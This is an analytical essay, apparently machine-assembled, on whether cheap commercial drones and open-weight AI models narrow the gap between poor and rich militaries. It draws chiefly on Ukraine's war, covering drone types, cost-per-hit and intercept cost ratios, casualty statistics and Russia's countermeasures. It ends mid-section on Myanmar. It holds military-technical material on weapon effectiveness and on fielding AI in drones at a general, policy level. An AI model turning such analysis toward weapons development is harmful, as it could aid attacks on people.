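# Commercial drones and open-weight AI models as equalizers for less wealthy militaries

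## Commercial drones, open-weight models and the idea of an equalizer

A commercial drone is an uncrewed aircraft sold for civilian use or built mainly from parts sold to civilians. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Both cost little compared with what rich states buy from defense contractors, and are available to governments and armed groups that could never afford an air force or an AI laboratory. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many writers have argued that cheap drones let poor armies fight rich ones on better terms, and some now make the same argument about AI models.

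Such a technology is usually called an "equalizer", meaning that it narrows the military gap between a poorer and a richer side, measured by what each can do to the other. The weaker side here is the state or armed group with less money, industry and heavy weaponry in a given conflict. A low price alone does not make a weapon an equalizer, because the gap remains if both sides buy it in proportion to their budgets.

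Georgetown Security Studies Review's *David vs. Goliath* makes the strongest version of the equalizer claim. It calls drones "the great equalizer", says that no barriers to precision strike remain, and compares the cost of a $400 drone with that of the $4 million tank it destroys. This comparison leaves out the cost of drones that fail to hit their targets. The article is also careless with facts. For example, it says Iran reverse-engineered a drone that Iran designed. It is therefore more useful as a statement of the claim than as evidence for it.

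### Kinds of drone

The camera quadcopter is a four-rotor drone sold off the shelf to photographers and hobbyists. The standard example is the Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI. DJI officially suspended business in Ukraine and Russia a few weeks into the war, yet Mavics remained among the most sought-after drones there, according to ECFR's *Drones in Ukraine and beyond*, and private donors supplied many of them. Soldiers use quadcopters mostly for observation. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study of the war's first year and a half by the Washington think tank CNAS, rated surveillance and finding targets for artillery as more important than dropping grenades, though videos of grenade drops get more attention.

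First-person-view (FPV) drones derive from hobby racing drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. Workshops assemble FPVs from Chinese components, and one Ukrainian manufacturer told The Insider that the cost starts at about $300. CNAS describes the FPV as a very cheap antitank weapon with roughly six times the range of the most advanced conventional one. However, it carries a small charge and needs a skilled pilot. It more often disables a large vehicle than destroys it, and artillery or aircraft then finish the vehicle off.

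One-way attack drones fly much farther and explode at their target. The Iranian Shahed-136 can fly at least 2,000 kilometers and costs somewhere between $20,000 and $50,000, according to OSMP's *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*, a guide from an online archive of munitions. The basic version has no remote pilot and uses satellite navigation to reach coordinates that its crew entered before launch, so OSMP classes it as a missile.

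Unlike quadcopters and FPVs, which are commercial drones, the Shahed is a state-made weapon. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, traces its manufacture to a state-owned Iranian company, and Russia now mass-produces its own version. The Shahed's electronics, however, come largely from the civilian market. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that documents weapons in war zones, examined 20 Shahed-pattern drones in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024. Hayes (2025) reports in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* that investigators could identify the brand of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these came from companies based outside Russia and Iran.

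Judged by its electronic parts, the Shahed would therefore count as a commercial drone, but judged by the industry behind it, it would not. This matters for the equalizer claim because an armed group that receives Shaheds from Iran depends on a patron that can stop the deliveries, while a group that buys quadcopters online depends on a market. Some cases fall in between. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* notes that dispersed garage workshops assemble many one-way attack drones, and judges the technology to be within reach of well-supported extremist organizations.

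Purpose-built military drones, such as the American Reaper or Russia's Orlan-10 surveillance aircraft, are another class, in which wealth and industrial capacity still give an advantage. CNAS found that Ukraine repeatedly out-innovated Russia with commercial drones but could not close Russia's lead in military drones, which can be used to observe and strike targets farther behind the front.

Nearly all these aircraft need radio signals to receive the pilot's commands or to navigate by satellite. Jamming blocks those signals with radio interference. CNAS ranked electronic warfare, which is mainly jamming, as the most effective way to stop drones. One response is terminal guidance, software that uses a drone's camera to steer it over the last stretch of its flight, after a person has chosen the target.

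### Autopilots, vision models and language models

Talk of "AI drones" and "open-source drones" tends to run together three sorts of software that have little in common.

Flight-control software, or an autopilot, keeps an aircraft stable and flies it between points on a map. ArduPilot, which hobbyists developed for model aircraft, is free, and anyone may read and change its code. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that Ukraine's security service used it in June 2025 to strike Russian air bases hundreds of miles from Ukraine. Chris Anderson, one of its creators, remarked that he had launched ArduPilot from his basement 18 years before. Such an autopilot needs no AI in the current sense, because it follows rules written by programmers and is not trained on data.

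A vision model recognizes objects in images. Developers train it on labeled pictures of trucks, for example, until it can mark trucks in new pictures. YOLO, a popular family of these models that dates from 2015, processes each image in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, describes companies that train small models on small datasets, often starting from free vision software. They do this so that the models run on inexpensive chips and engineers can retrain them quickly.

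An edge chip is a small processor that runs AI software on the drone itself. Nvidia's Jetson is the most widely fielded. *Cloud to Edge* (2026), a benchmark of small computer boards, reports that such hardware draws 5 to 25 watts, compared with 300 to 380 watts or more for one data center processor. The chip shares a battery with the motors that keep the drone in the air, so power consumption largely determines which models a drone can run.

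Large language models, by contrast, learn from enormous quantities of text, and a single model can summarize reports, translate, answer questions and write computer code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls systems with this breadth "general-purpose AI", and their breadth makes them larger and slower. According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, the strongest general-purpose models need too much memory to fit on a drone and respond too slowly for many flying tasks. The institute expects it to take at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model as capable as today's best, and even then it would still have to be shown to work in flight. For now, a poor army can best use a large language model on the ground, in a headquarters or on a programmer's computer.

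Evidence about one kind of software is therefore weak evidence about another. A drone that holds its course to a truck after jamming has cut off the pilot is probably using a small vision model, which a rule against releasing large language models would not have covered. A language model can contribute indirectly by helping a programmer write autopilot and vision software. For this reason, GovAI recommends that AI companies watch for hostile states using their coding tools to develop drones.

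### What it means to hold the weights

Training a model consists of adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the output is good. Whoever has the file of weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file and lets users reach the model only through its own service, where it can monitor them and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight families, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian developers adapt all of them for government and military applications. ("Open-weight" promises less than "open-source": a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and methods private.)

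For an army, the most immediate difference is that an open-weight model works offline, so jamming cannot interrupt it and no foreign company sees the questions users ask.

A military that holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. An intelligence unit could fine-tune a model on its own intercepted messages without showing them to anyone. GovAI points out that drone developers cannot fine-tune the leading American closed models on military data, and that the companies may be unwilling to let copies run in combat zones, where an enemy could steal the weights. The Pentagon has this problem as much as anyone, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

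A company that sells access to a model can close a customer's account, but it cannot delete published weights from other people's computers. Safeguards that depend on monitoring what users ask also don't work outside the company's service. Publication is in that sense permanent, which is why people argue much more sharply over releasing weights than over selling access.

Having an open-weight model does not ensure that a military can use it well. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. Those figures describe the general public, and an army needs only a few capable people and some computers, but some weaker sides have trouble finding even those.

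### Who gains from a new weapon

An established account of how military innovations spread is adoption-capacity theory, from Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, how far and how fast an innovation spreads depends on the money needed to adopt it, which Horowitz calls financial intensity, and the organizational capital needed, which is roughly an institution's ability to change how it works.

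His cases differ in how much money and reorganization they require. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead of building their own. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganization, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is inexpensive but requires much more organizational change. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, older organizations with methods that had worked for them, did not. Similarly, the new dreadnought battleships helped Germany gain on Britain before the First World War, partly because Germany had no large outdated fleet to overhaul.

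Almost anyone can afford a $300 drone, so under the theory, the effect of cheap drones depends on how much an organization must change to use them. If it must change little, drones will spread to everyone, including the weaker side's enemy, and any advantage will be short. If it must change a lot, the advantage should go to whoever reorganizes faster. That could well be the poorer side, since a militia that never had an air force has no air force habits to unlearn. Wealthy militaries also face organizational difficulties. Steckler (2026), writing about the US military, argues that trust in AI systems will determine how widely soldiers use them, and that the Pentagon has to earn that trust through testing and clear requirements.

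Horowitz's later work with Schwartz, *Stealth and Scale* (2024), concerns cost. For decades the United States had a near-monopoly on precision strike, which required surveillance to find targets, aircraft or ships to launch from, guided munitions, and people trained in a doctrine for using them together. Few states could afford all of this or make it work. Better manufacturing, commercial satellites, the spread of knowledge about guidance, and progress in autonomy and AI have since made the basics available to weak states and armed groups. *Stealth and Scale* calls the result "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. It argues that each weapon costs so little that an attacker can afford to lose most of them and sustain a success rate of 10 or 20 percent. It does not claim that precise mass replaces expensive forces. In its account, submarines and stealth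 aircraft keep their value because an enemy has to find them before it can hit them.

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that advanced weapons require laboratories, test ranges, factories and experience that countries cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using them requires organizational and infrastructural support. They tested this on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at its railroads. They noted that most states lacked the communications satellites to fly drones much beyond 100 kilometers, and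 that Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers. They also argued that mortars and car bombs offered terrorists better value than drones.

Parts of this argument now look wrong. The brothers dismissed Turkish and Iranian drones, but by 2022 Turkish-made TB2s were bombing Russian columns on the way to Kyiv and Russia was importing Iranian Shaheds. The premise about borrowing is a more serious weakness, because almost all the technology in an FPV drone comes from consumer electronics, whose makers had already paid for the laboratories and factories. A pilot a few kilometers from the target also needs no satellite.

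The claim about organization has held up better, I would say even in the war that people usually cite against it.

CNAS describes volunteer networks that set up training courses and worked out best practice for Ukrainian and Russian drone crews, and CSIS counts private drone schools among the most important reasons Russia could put new systems to use. Ukraine is also an easier test of the equalizer idea than it looks. Horowitz and Schwartz rank its economy 57th in the world, so it is poor compared with Russia but far richer than most rebel movements. The Ukrainian evidence cannot show whether a side with much less industry and schooling can do the same.

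### Three questions for every case

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things, so it helps to put the same questions to each conflict.

One test of an equalizer is whether it lets the weaker side do something it previously could not do by any means. Long-range drones clearly meet this test in Ukraine, which CNAS judged would otherwise have had no way to hit targets deep inside Russia. A group that uses a quadcopter to do what its mortars already did has gained convenience, or perhaps some accuracy, but not a new ability.

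Cheap technology narrows the gap between two militaries only if the poorer one gains more from it, and the richer one can buy it too. Ukraine pioneered attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones, and Russia copied them in time to use them against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. An open-weight model gives neither side a lead by itself, since both can download the same file on the same day. Any lead has to come from something else, such as better data, more chips or more skilled people.

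A military's gain from these technologies may not last, because opponents learn to jam, suppliers stop selling, and designs leak. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that an adversary can replicate drone hardware within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to copy. A gain that lasts only months can still decide a battle or save a town, but a count of successes from one good season is weak evidence of the balance between the two sides a year later.

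## What cheap drones replace and what each hit costs in Ukraine

Neither side's aircraft have been able to operate freely over the front in Ukraine. Russia lost nearly a dozen modern fighters and bombers in the first two weeks of the invasion, according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2025), and at that rate its air force would not have lasted a year. By the end of 2022 Russian pilots avoided the front altogether, though they have since returned with glide bombs released from well behind their own lines. Ukraine also lost almost all of its large Turkish-made TB2 drones within months because they could not survive dense air defenses.

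Armies normally use aircraft, artillery and guided missiles to hit targets their infantry cannot reach, and Ukraine was short of all three. Russia fired more artillery than Ukraine for most of the war. A policy brief from the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, describes the first armed first-person-view (FPV) drones as an improvisation against Russian armor when Western weapons were arriving too slowly.

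FPV drones first replaced antitank missiles, then took on a growing part of artillery's work, hitting vehicles, guns and soldiers that an observation drone had already found. Larger "bomber" drones, which drop their charges and fly home, do some of what mortars did. Drones also carry out battlefield air interdiction, meaning attacks on supply roads and other targets behind the front, which used to require an air force. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, reports that by early 2025 Russian drones were doing this systematically behind the entire Ukrainian front. One-way attack drones stand in for cruise missiles, and small interceptor drones now replace some air-defense missiles.

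FPV drones only partly replace artillery. A pilot can steer one around a corner to follow a truck, which no shell can do, but its small charge will not break open a concrete bunker, and a few FPVs cannot keep soldiers along a whole trench line under cover for an hour.

### Output, losses and who counts them

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. His count excludes bombers, fixed-wing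 drones and interceptors, so the two figures may well be compatible.

The fullest tally of what these drones do is the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), which reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January 1 and October 25, 2026. Monthly casualties ranged from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. October was on course to pass March, with about 1,113 casualties a day compared with 1,096. Crews upload a video of each hit to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system. Brave1, a government body that promotes defense technology, then checks the video.

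Casualty counts backed by drone footage are better evidence than most wartime casualty claims, but they are still one side's count of the other's losses. Crews also earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for drones, jamming equipment and ground robots. This steers equipment toward crews that use it well, but it also gives every crew a reason to claim as much as the checkers will accept. Video often doesn't show whether a man who fell was wounded, or whether another drone had already hit him.

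Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties from all causes in June 2026 at 39,490, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026*. The ministry's drone count for that month, 27,072, is about 69 percent of that total. Egmont's brief gives around three-quarters. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a much higher claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, that drones make more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes. The casualty share of about 70 to 75 percent is more useful, because Fedorov's figure measures strikes rather than casualties, and a shell that lands in a treeline leaves no video to count.

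Western intelligence gives some support to the totals, though not to the share. The British intelligence chief Anne Keast-Butler said in May 2026 that 500,000 Russian soldiers had been killed. At two or three wounded for each death, that implies 1.5 to 2 million casualties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. The General Staff's figure is lower, at 1.4 million.

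### The cost of one disabled target

The price of a drone is a poor guide to the price of a result, because most drones fail. The expected cost of disabling one target is

**cost per disabled target = unit cost ÷ (chance of arriving × chance of disabling on arrival)**

The product in the brackets is the chance that any one drone succeeds. If that chance is one in ten, a crew uses ten drones per success on average, so each success costs ten times the price of a drone.

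A fair recent figure for the unit cost of an FPV drone is $400. A drone at that price destroyed a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter worth $19 million, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026).

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 study by the London defense think tank RUSI, found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* reports a matching Ukrainian military estimate that 20 to 40 percent of each side's FPVs succeed.

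The chance that a drone disables its target once it arrives is the least certain input. RUSI found that most FPVs that hit an armored vehicle did not destroy it, but a vehicle can be out of action without being destroyed. One half is a reasonable guess for an armored vehicle, and the chance is close to one for a soldier in the open.

With these inputs, disabling an armored vehicle costs between $400 / (0.4 × 0.5) = $2,000 and $400 / (0.2 × 0.5) = $4,000. If only a quarter of arriving drones disable the vehicle, the range doubles to $4,000–$8,000. Hitting a soldier in the open costs $1,000 to $2,000.

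Rough calculations from newer figures give results within or close to RUSI's range, so the failure rate does not seem to have changed much. A report by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, covers the 358 days to June 2026. As relayed by razomua.media, it lists 1.65 million missions and 350,000 verified targets, or about one target for every five missions. At $400 a mission, each target would cost roughly $1,900. The comparison is loose because some missions only observe, a bomber may hit several targets in one flight, and Brovdi counted targets struck, not necessarily disabled. For 2025, Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports almost 820,000 video-confirmed hits. That is equivalent to 18 percent of the 4.5 million FPVs built that year, or 34 percent of the roughly 2.4 million drones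 that Ukrainian forces used up, based on the Australian figure of 200,000 a month.

Brovdi's own costs are lower. He told Reuters that killing one Russian soldier cost about $918 on average over the past year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Strategy Leaves Russia Losing More Troops Than It Can Replace* reports his force's earlier estimate of $882 per confirmed strike on personnel. At one target for every five missions, that works out to about $176 a mission, less than the price of an FPV. The figure is probably this low because reusable bombers account for many of the strikes and because it leaves out some of the drones that failed.

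Only 817 of the 350,000 targets on Brovdi's list were tanks, or about one in 430. In the national figures for 2025, about 29,000 of the 820,000 hits were on heavy weapons such as tanks and artillery. The comparison of a $400 drone with a $4 million tank therefore describes a rare event. Ukraine more often uses a few drones to hit one or two infantrymen.

These rare events still matter. Ukraine could have used 47,000 drones at $400 each to destroy the $19 million helicopter, and the drones would still have cost less than the helicopter. Chiu also reports that Germany paid for 50,000 drones from the same manufacturer. If they cost the same, the order came to about $20 million, roughly the price of one helicopter.

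The FPV compares well on cost with the weapons it replaced, even when failed drones are counted. If a guided antitank missile disabled its target eight times in ten, it would have to cost no more than $3,200 to match an FPV at $4,000 per disabled vehicle. A Javelin, the best-known American model, costs upward of $100,000. A new Western artillery shell costs several thousand dollars, so artillery is more expensive than the FPV if it needs more than one or two shells to stop a vehicle, and it usually needs many to stop a moving one. But artillery can fire in fog, at night and under jamming, and it does not need a pilot for each shell.

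The formula also leaves out much of what an army pays for. It omits:

- the observation drone that finds the target, and its crew
- training, and the loss of trained pilots, whom both armies hunt
- days when wind, fog or rain keeps small drones on the ground
- range, since a cheap FPV reaches only the first stretch behind the front unless another drone carries it or relays its signal
- drones that never worked. Brovdi complained to Ukrinform that the state kept buying models that had lost their effectiveness, so that pilots received more drones while the list of targets hit did not grow.

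Additional drones also seem to produce fewer hits each than earlier ones did. Ukraine said its drones hit 16,262 Russian soldiers in July 2025, according to Forces News, and its defense ministry's figure for July 2026 is 30,272, or 1.9 times as many. Drone deliveries from the ministry's procurement agency rose much faster, to almost 3.7 times the level of a year earlier, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. Some of the extra drones were used for other tasks, such as shooting down Russian drones. Large groups of Russian soldiers have also become harder to find. Firsov describes assault groups that had 30–50 men early in the war and now have two to four.

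Each hit costs much more in long-range attacks. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site in Russia, about 10 get through, and each drone costs between $20,000 and $80,000, according to a RUSI study summarized in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones*. Ukraine therefore spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each drone that gets through, whether or not it damages anything. The upper figure is close to the cost of a cruise missile, which carries a much bigger warhead. The success rate of 7 to 10 percent is also at or below the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range that Horowitz and Schwartz thought an attacker could sustain. Ukraine continues these attacks because a refinery or an air base is worth far more than a truck, and because it has few cruise missiles to use instead.

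### The attack-to-defense cost ratio

A weapon that misses its target can still be costly to the defender if it is expensive to stop. The attack-to-defense cost ratio is the price of the attacking weapon divided by what the defender spends to stop it. A ratio below 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker in each exchange.

The Shahed is the usual example of a cheap drone. It is slow, propeller-driven and, at $20,000 to $50,000, cheap enough to send by the hundred. The Patriot, an American air-defense missile built to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, costs roughly $4 million, according to Egmont. Axios' *Cheap drones transform global battlefield* gives a price of about $14,000 for the Merops, an interceptor drone that Ukrainian forces tested in combat and the US Army has since bought. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that pays for interceptor drones, told Powers's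 newspaper that its models cost under $2,000 and bring down Gerans, the Russian-built Shaheds.

| Defender's weapon | Price | Ratio for a $20,000 Shahed | Ratio for a $50,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | about $4 million | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| Merops interceptor drone | about $14,000 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | under $2,000 | over 10 | over 25 |

A defender spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker when it uses Patriots, but only 4 to 10 percent as much when it uses the cheapest interceptors.

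These ratios hold only if every interceptor hits. Dividing the interceptor's price by its chance of hitting corrects for misses, as in the cost-per-hit formula. A $2,000 interceptor breaks even against a $20,000 Shahed if it hits one time in ten. A Merops has to hit 70 percent of the time to break even against the cheap Shahed, but only 28 percent of the time against the expensive one.

Iran's drone campaign against the Gulf states in March 2026 shows the unfavorable cost ratio in practice. The defenders stopped most of the drones, but less than two days into the conflict American media were reporting worries about running out of interceptors. On March 10 a drone caused a fire at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, and the operator shut down a refinery that can process 922,000 barrels a day. The ratio compares only the two weapons and leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting.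 Spending $4 million to save such a refinery is well worth it while there are missiles left. The more serious problem is that factories produce Shaheds faster than Patriot missiles.

Interceptor drones ease that shortage too. Brovdi's force claims to have intercepted 7,633 Shahed-type drones in the year to June 2026. Using one Patriot missile for each would have cost around $30 billion in total, and nobody could have supplied that many missiles.

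*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares the number of long-range drones Russia launched each week with the number Ukraine stopped. Ukraine's interceptor flights rose by almost 55 percent between February and March 2026, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and its attacks then fell noticeably.

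The respite was short, as Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Interceptors built for propeller-driven Shaheds have trouble catching jets, so the favorable ratio in the table's last row does not apply to jet drones. Ukraine has developed faster interceptors but, as of October, had not yet mass-produced them. In the meantime, it also uses aircraft and other more expensive defenses. Jet drones presumably cost Russia more too, which would partly restore the ratio, but reliable prices for either side's new models are hard to find.

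### How Russia answered

Russia's first advantage was that it could copy drones and build them in quantity. Harasym and colleagues describe new assembly buildings going up throughout the year at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, where Russia makes its own Shaheds. The Ukrainian General Staff says Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence puts the plan at 7.3 million, according to RBC-Ukraine. If these figures are right, Russia made a little over 4 million in 2025, almost as many as Ukraine.

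Most of the drones Russia mass-produces began outside the government. According to CSIS, volunteers and civilian engineers try out designs in garages, soldiers test them in combat, and the government then pays to standardize and manufacture the ones that work. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, was developed this way. Moscow leaves the early experiments to amateurs and relies on the state for buying in bulk, which large states do well. This fits badly with the picture of a nimble Ukraine fighting a bureaucratic Russia.

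Russia also created specialist drone units, above all the Rubikon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. ISW reported in a review of Russian drone developments in the fall of 2025 that Russian military bloggers credit Rubikon with destroying many of Ukraine's heavy bomber drones. Ukraine had fitted some of those bombers with jammers that blocked Russian interceptors, so Russian crews turned to drones that jamming could not stop.

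Fiber-optic drones unreel a hair-thin glass cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture in place of radio. Radio jamming therefore has no effect, and the picture stays clear down to the ground. But the cable can snag, and its weight reduces the drone's explosive charge and range. One expert told Army Technology that fiber-optic drones reportedly fail to hit a target as much as 80 percent of the time, which is no better than the worst figure in RUSI's range for FPVs in general. If that is right, jamming is only one of several reasons why drones fail, along with poor piloting, faulty parts and not finding anything worth hitting.

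Russia has also extended the reach of its cheap drones. Molniyas and Orlan reconnaissance aircraft carry small FPVs toward the Ukrainian rear before releasing them, and relay drones pass on the pilot's signal. Some Shaheds now have cameras and a radio link, so a pilot can chase a moving target. In October 2025, Russian sources published footage of one hitting a locomotive in the Chernihiv region. Russia has fitted reconnaissance drones with receivers that detect an approaching interceptor's radio signal, so the drones can steer away and jam the interceptor's video. CSIS thinks Russia has probably also fielded the V2U, a drone that chooses targets without a pilot.

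ISW's review also lists what Russia lacked. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv saw mostly radio-controlled FPVs because the Russians did not have enough pilots trained to fly fiber-optic drones. A Russian military blogger who used to train assault troops complained that the command had not given units enough relay drones. Russia also had no equivalent of Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces rely on. It had only a distant satellite with a delayed signal and partial coverage of Ukraine.

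### How much of the lead is left

Ukraine's lead has changed hands more than once, and the answer depends on which kind of drone one asks about.

By early 2025 Russia had caught up with Ukraine in drone warfare near the front and was ahead in some respects. Its fiber-optic drones and its attacks on supply roads hurt Ukraine badly. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) found that in January 2026 Ukraine still trailed in mass-producing fiber-optic drones of consistent quality. One soldier described his unit risking a trip to return faulty drones and fetch working ones.

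Ukraine then recovered much of that ground. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that in under four months the army received 92 percent as many fiber-optic drones as in the whole previous year. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that by late April, 32 percent of the drones Ukraine used were fiber-optic, against 24 percent of Russia's, and that Ukraine was using 30 percent more drones overall. StrategyPage is not a strong source for numbers this exact, but other evidence points in the same direction. In May, *Russia warns war costs are ravaging its finances* (Ma, 2026) referred to Ukrainian "drone overmatch" in a headline.

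ISW calculates that in the first half of 2026 Russian forces took only 28 percent as much territory as in the first half of 2025. Even that overstates Russia's gains, because the 2026 figure includes land its soldiers infiltrated but did not control. In June, Russia suffered about 1,300 casualties for each square kilometer it took. By Ukrainian figures, Russian losses matched or exceeded recruitment for five months in a row. Drones don't account for all of this, but they caused most of the casualties.

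Ukraine's advantage in numbers is smaller than these results suggest. If Ukraine makes 8 or 9 million FPVs this year and Russia makes the 7.3 million it plans, Ukraine will have made about 10 to 23 percent more, though Russia may fall short. With numbers this close, Ukraine's edge must come largely from how it uses its drones and from Russia being the side that sends men across open ground, since cheap drones would help defenders even if both sides had the same ones.

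The air war over cities and refineries has recently shifted in Russia's favor. Interceptor drones gave Ukraine the advantage in the spring, but Russia regained part of it in the summer with jet-powered drones. Zelensky says captured Russian documents show $12 billion set aside for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Ukraine's long-range drones have also struggled against Russian defenses. The FP-1, a one-way attack drone, surprised Russian air defenders when it appeared in late 2024. Its success rate then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery in 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*.

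Ukraine no longer has its early lead, which consisted of having weapons that Russia lacked. As of late 2026, it has regained an advantage at the front, but it would probably lose that advantage again within a year if it stopped changing its drones.

### Artillery, mines and infantry

In the 2026 figures, drones cause about 70 percent of the enemy's casualties. Brovdi's force, with 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel, says it accounts for a third of Russian losses. Many soldiers and analysts hold that drones complement older weapons rather than replace them, and CNAS took this view of the war's first year and a half, but the 2026 figures make a strong version of the claim hard to defend.

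A weaker version of the claim still holds, because casualty counts attribute each loss only to the last weapon that hit the target. A minefield that forces vehicles onto one road makes the drone pilot's job easier, and so does artillery that keeps a column from dispersing. Infantry in a trench give the attacker a reason to cross open ground. If any of these disappeared, drones would have fewer exposed targets and each hit would cost more. The cost formula cannot show this because the chance of success is one of its inputs.

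Drones also cannot hold ground. Even Firsov, who thinks their numbers transformed the war, says Russia can take territory only with infantry assaults. This has helped Ukraine so far, because it is mostly defending. Russia continued to advance in 2026, slowly and with enormous losses, by sending men forward in twos and threes. An army that wanted to retake land would need to do something similar under enemy drones, and cheap FPVs have not been shown to make this easier.

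The categories of weapon also increasingly overlap. Russian crews, for example, have used Shaheds to drop mines on roads well behind the front. It makes more sense to say that drones have taken over much of the hitting but still depend on other weapons and infantry to create targets.

### Who pays

Even at $400 each, 8 million drones cost $3.2 billion, not counting crews, bombers, interceptors or long-range drones. Ukraine's foreign partners help pay for this. The defense ministry credited them as well as Ukrainian industry when it announced its jump in orders and deliveries in October 2026. Powers reports that the European Union paid out 1.2 billion euros for Ukraine's defense that month, and that 15.4 billion euros of the EU support available by the end of the year was still unused.

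Money now limits Ukraine's drone supply more than factory capacity does. Brovdi told the Associated Press in August that his forces had only 14 percent of what they would need to run their campaign against Russian bases and supply lines in Crimea at full capacity. He said Ukrainian manufacturers could build the drones, but allied money arrived too slowly. He estimated that faster payments would allow seven times as many strikes (Arhirova, 2026, *Crimea strikes could rise sevenfold if Western funds came faster*). A commander seeking funds has good reason to state the shortage strongly, but the Australian Army Research Centre also said further growth in output depended on foreign financing.

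Ukraine's reliance on aid limits how far its case supports the equalizer claim. Allied money bought far more hits when spent on cheap drones than it would have if spent on antitank missiles. But Ukraine still needed that money, and a poor army without rich allies would face the same $400 price with a much smaller budget.

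## How Myanmar's resistance gained a drone advantage and lost much of it

The armed groups fighting Myanmar's military have no allies like Ukraine's. Their war began in 2021, when the military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi and killed hundreds of protesters. Many other protesters then left the cities and formed militias called People's Defense Forces (PDFs). Some PDFs answer to the National Unity Government, a shadow government opposed to the junta, while others raise their own money and command themselves. The PDFs fight alongside ethnic armed organizations, which are better armed and have sought self-rule in the borderlands for decades.

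Myanmar's resistance faced an army of 350,000 with artillery, Chinese and Russian jets, and the country's oil and gas revenue, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), a study from the London School of Economics (LSE). The new militias were so short of rifles and ammunition that they relied at first on homemade bombs.

### Shops, smugglers and tutorials

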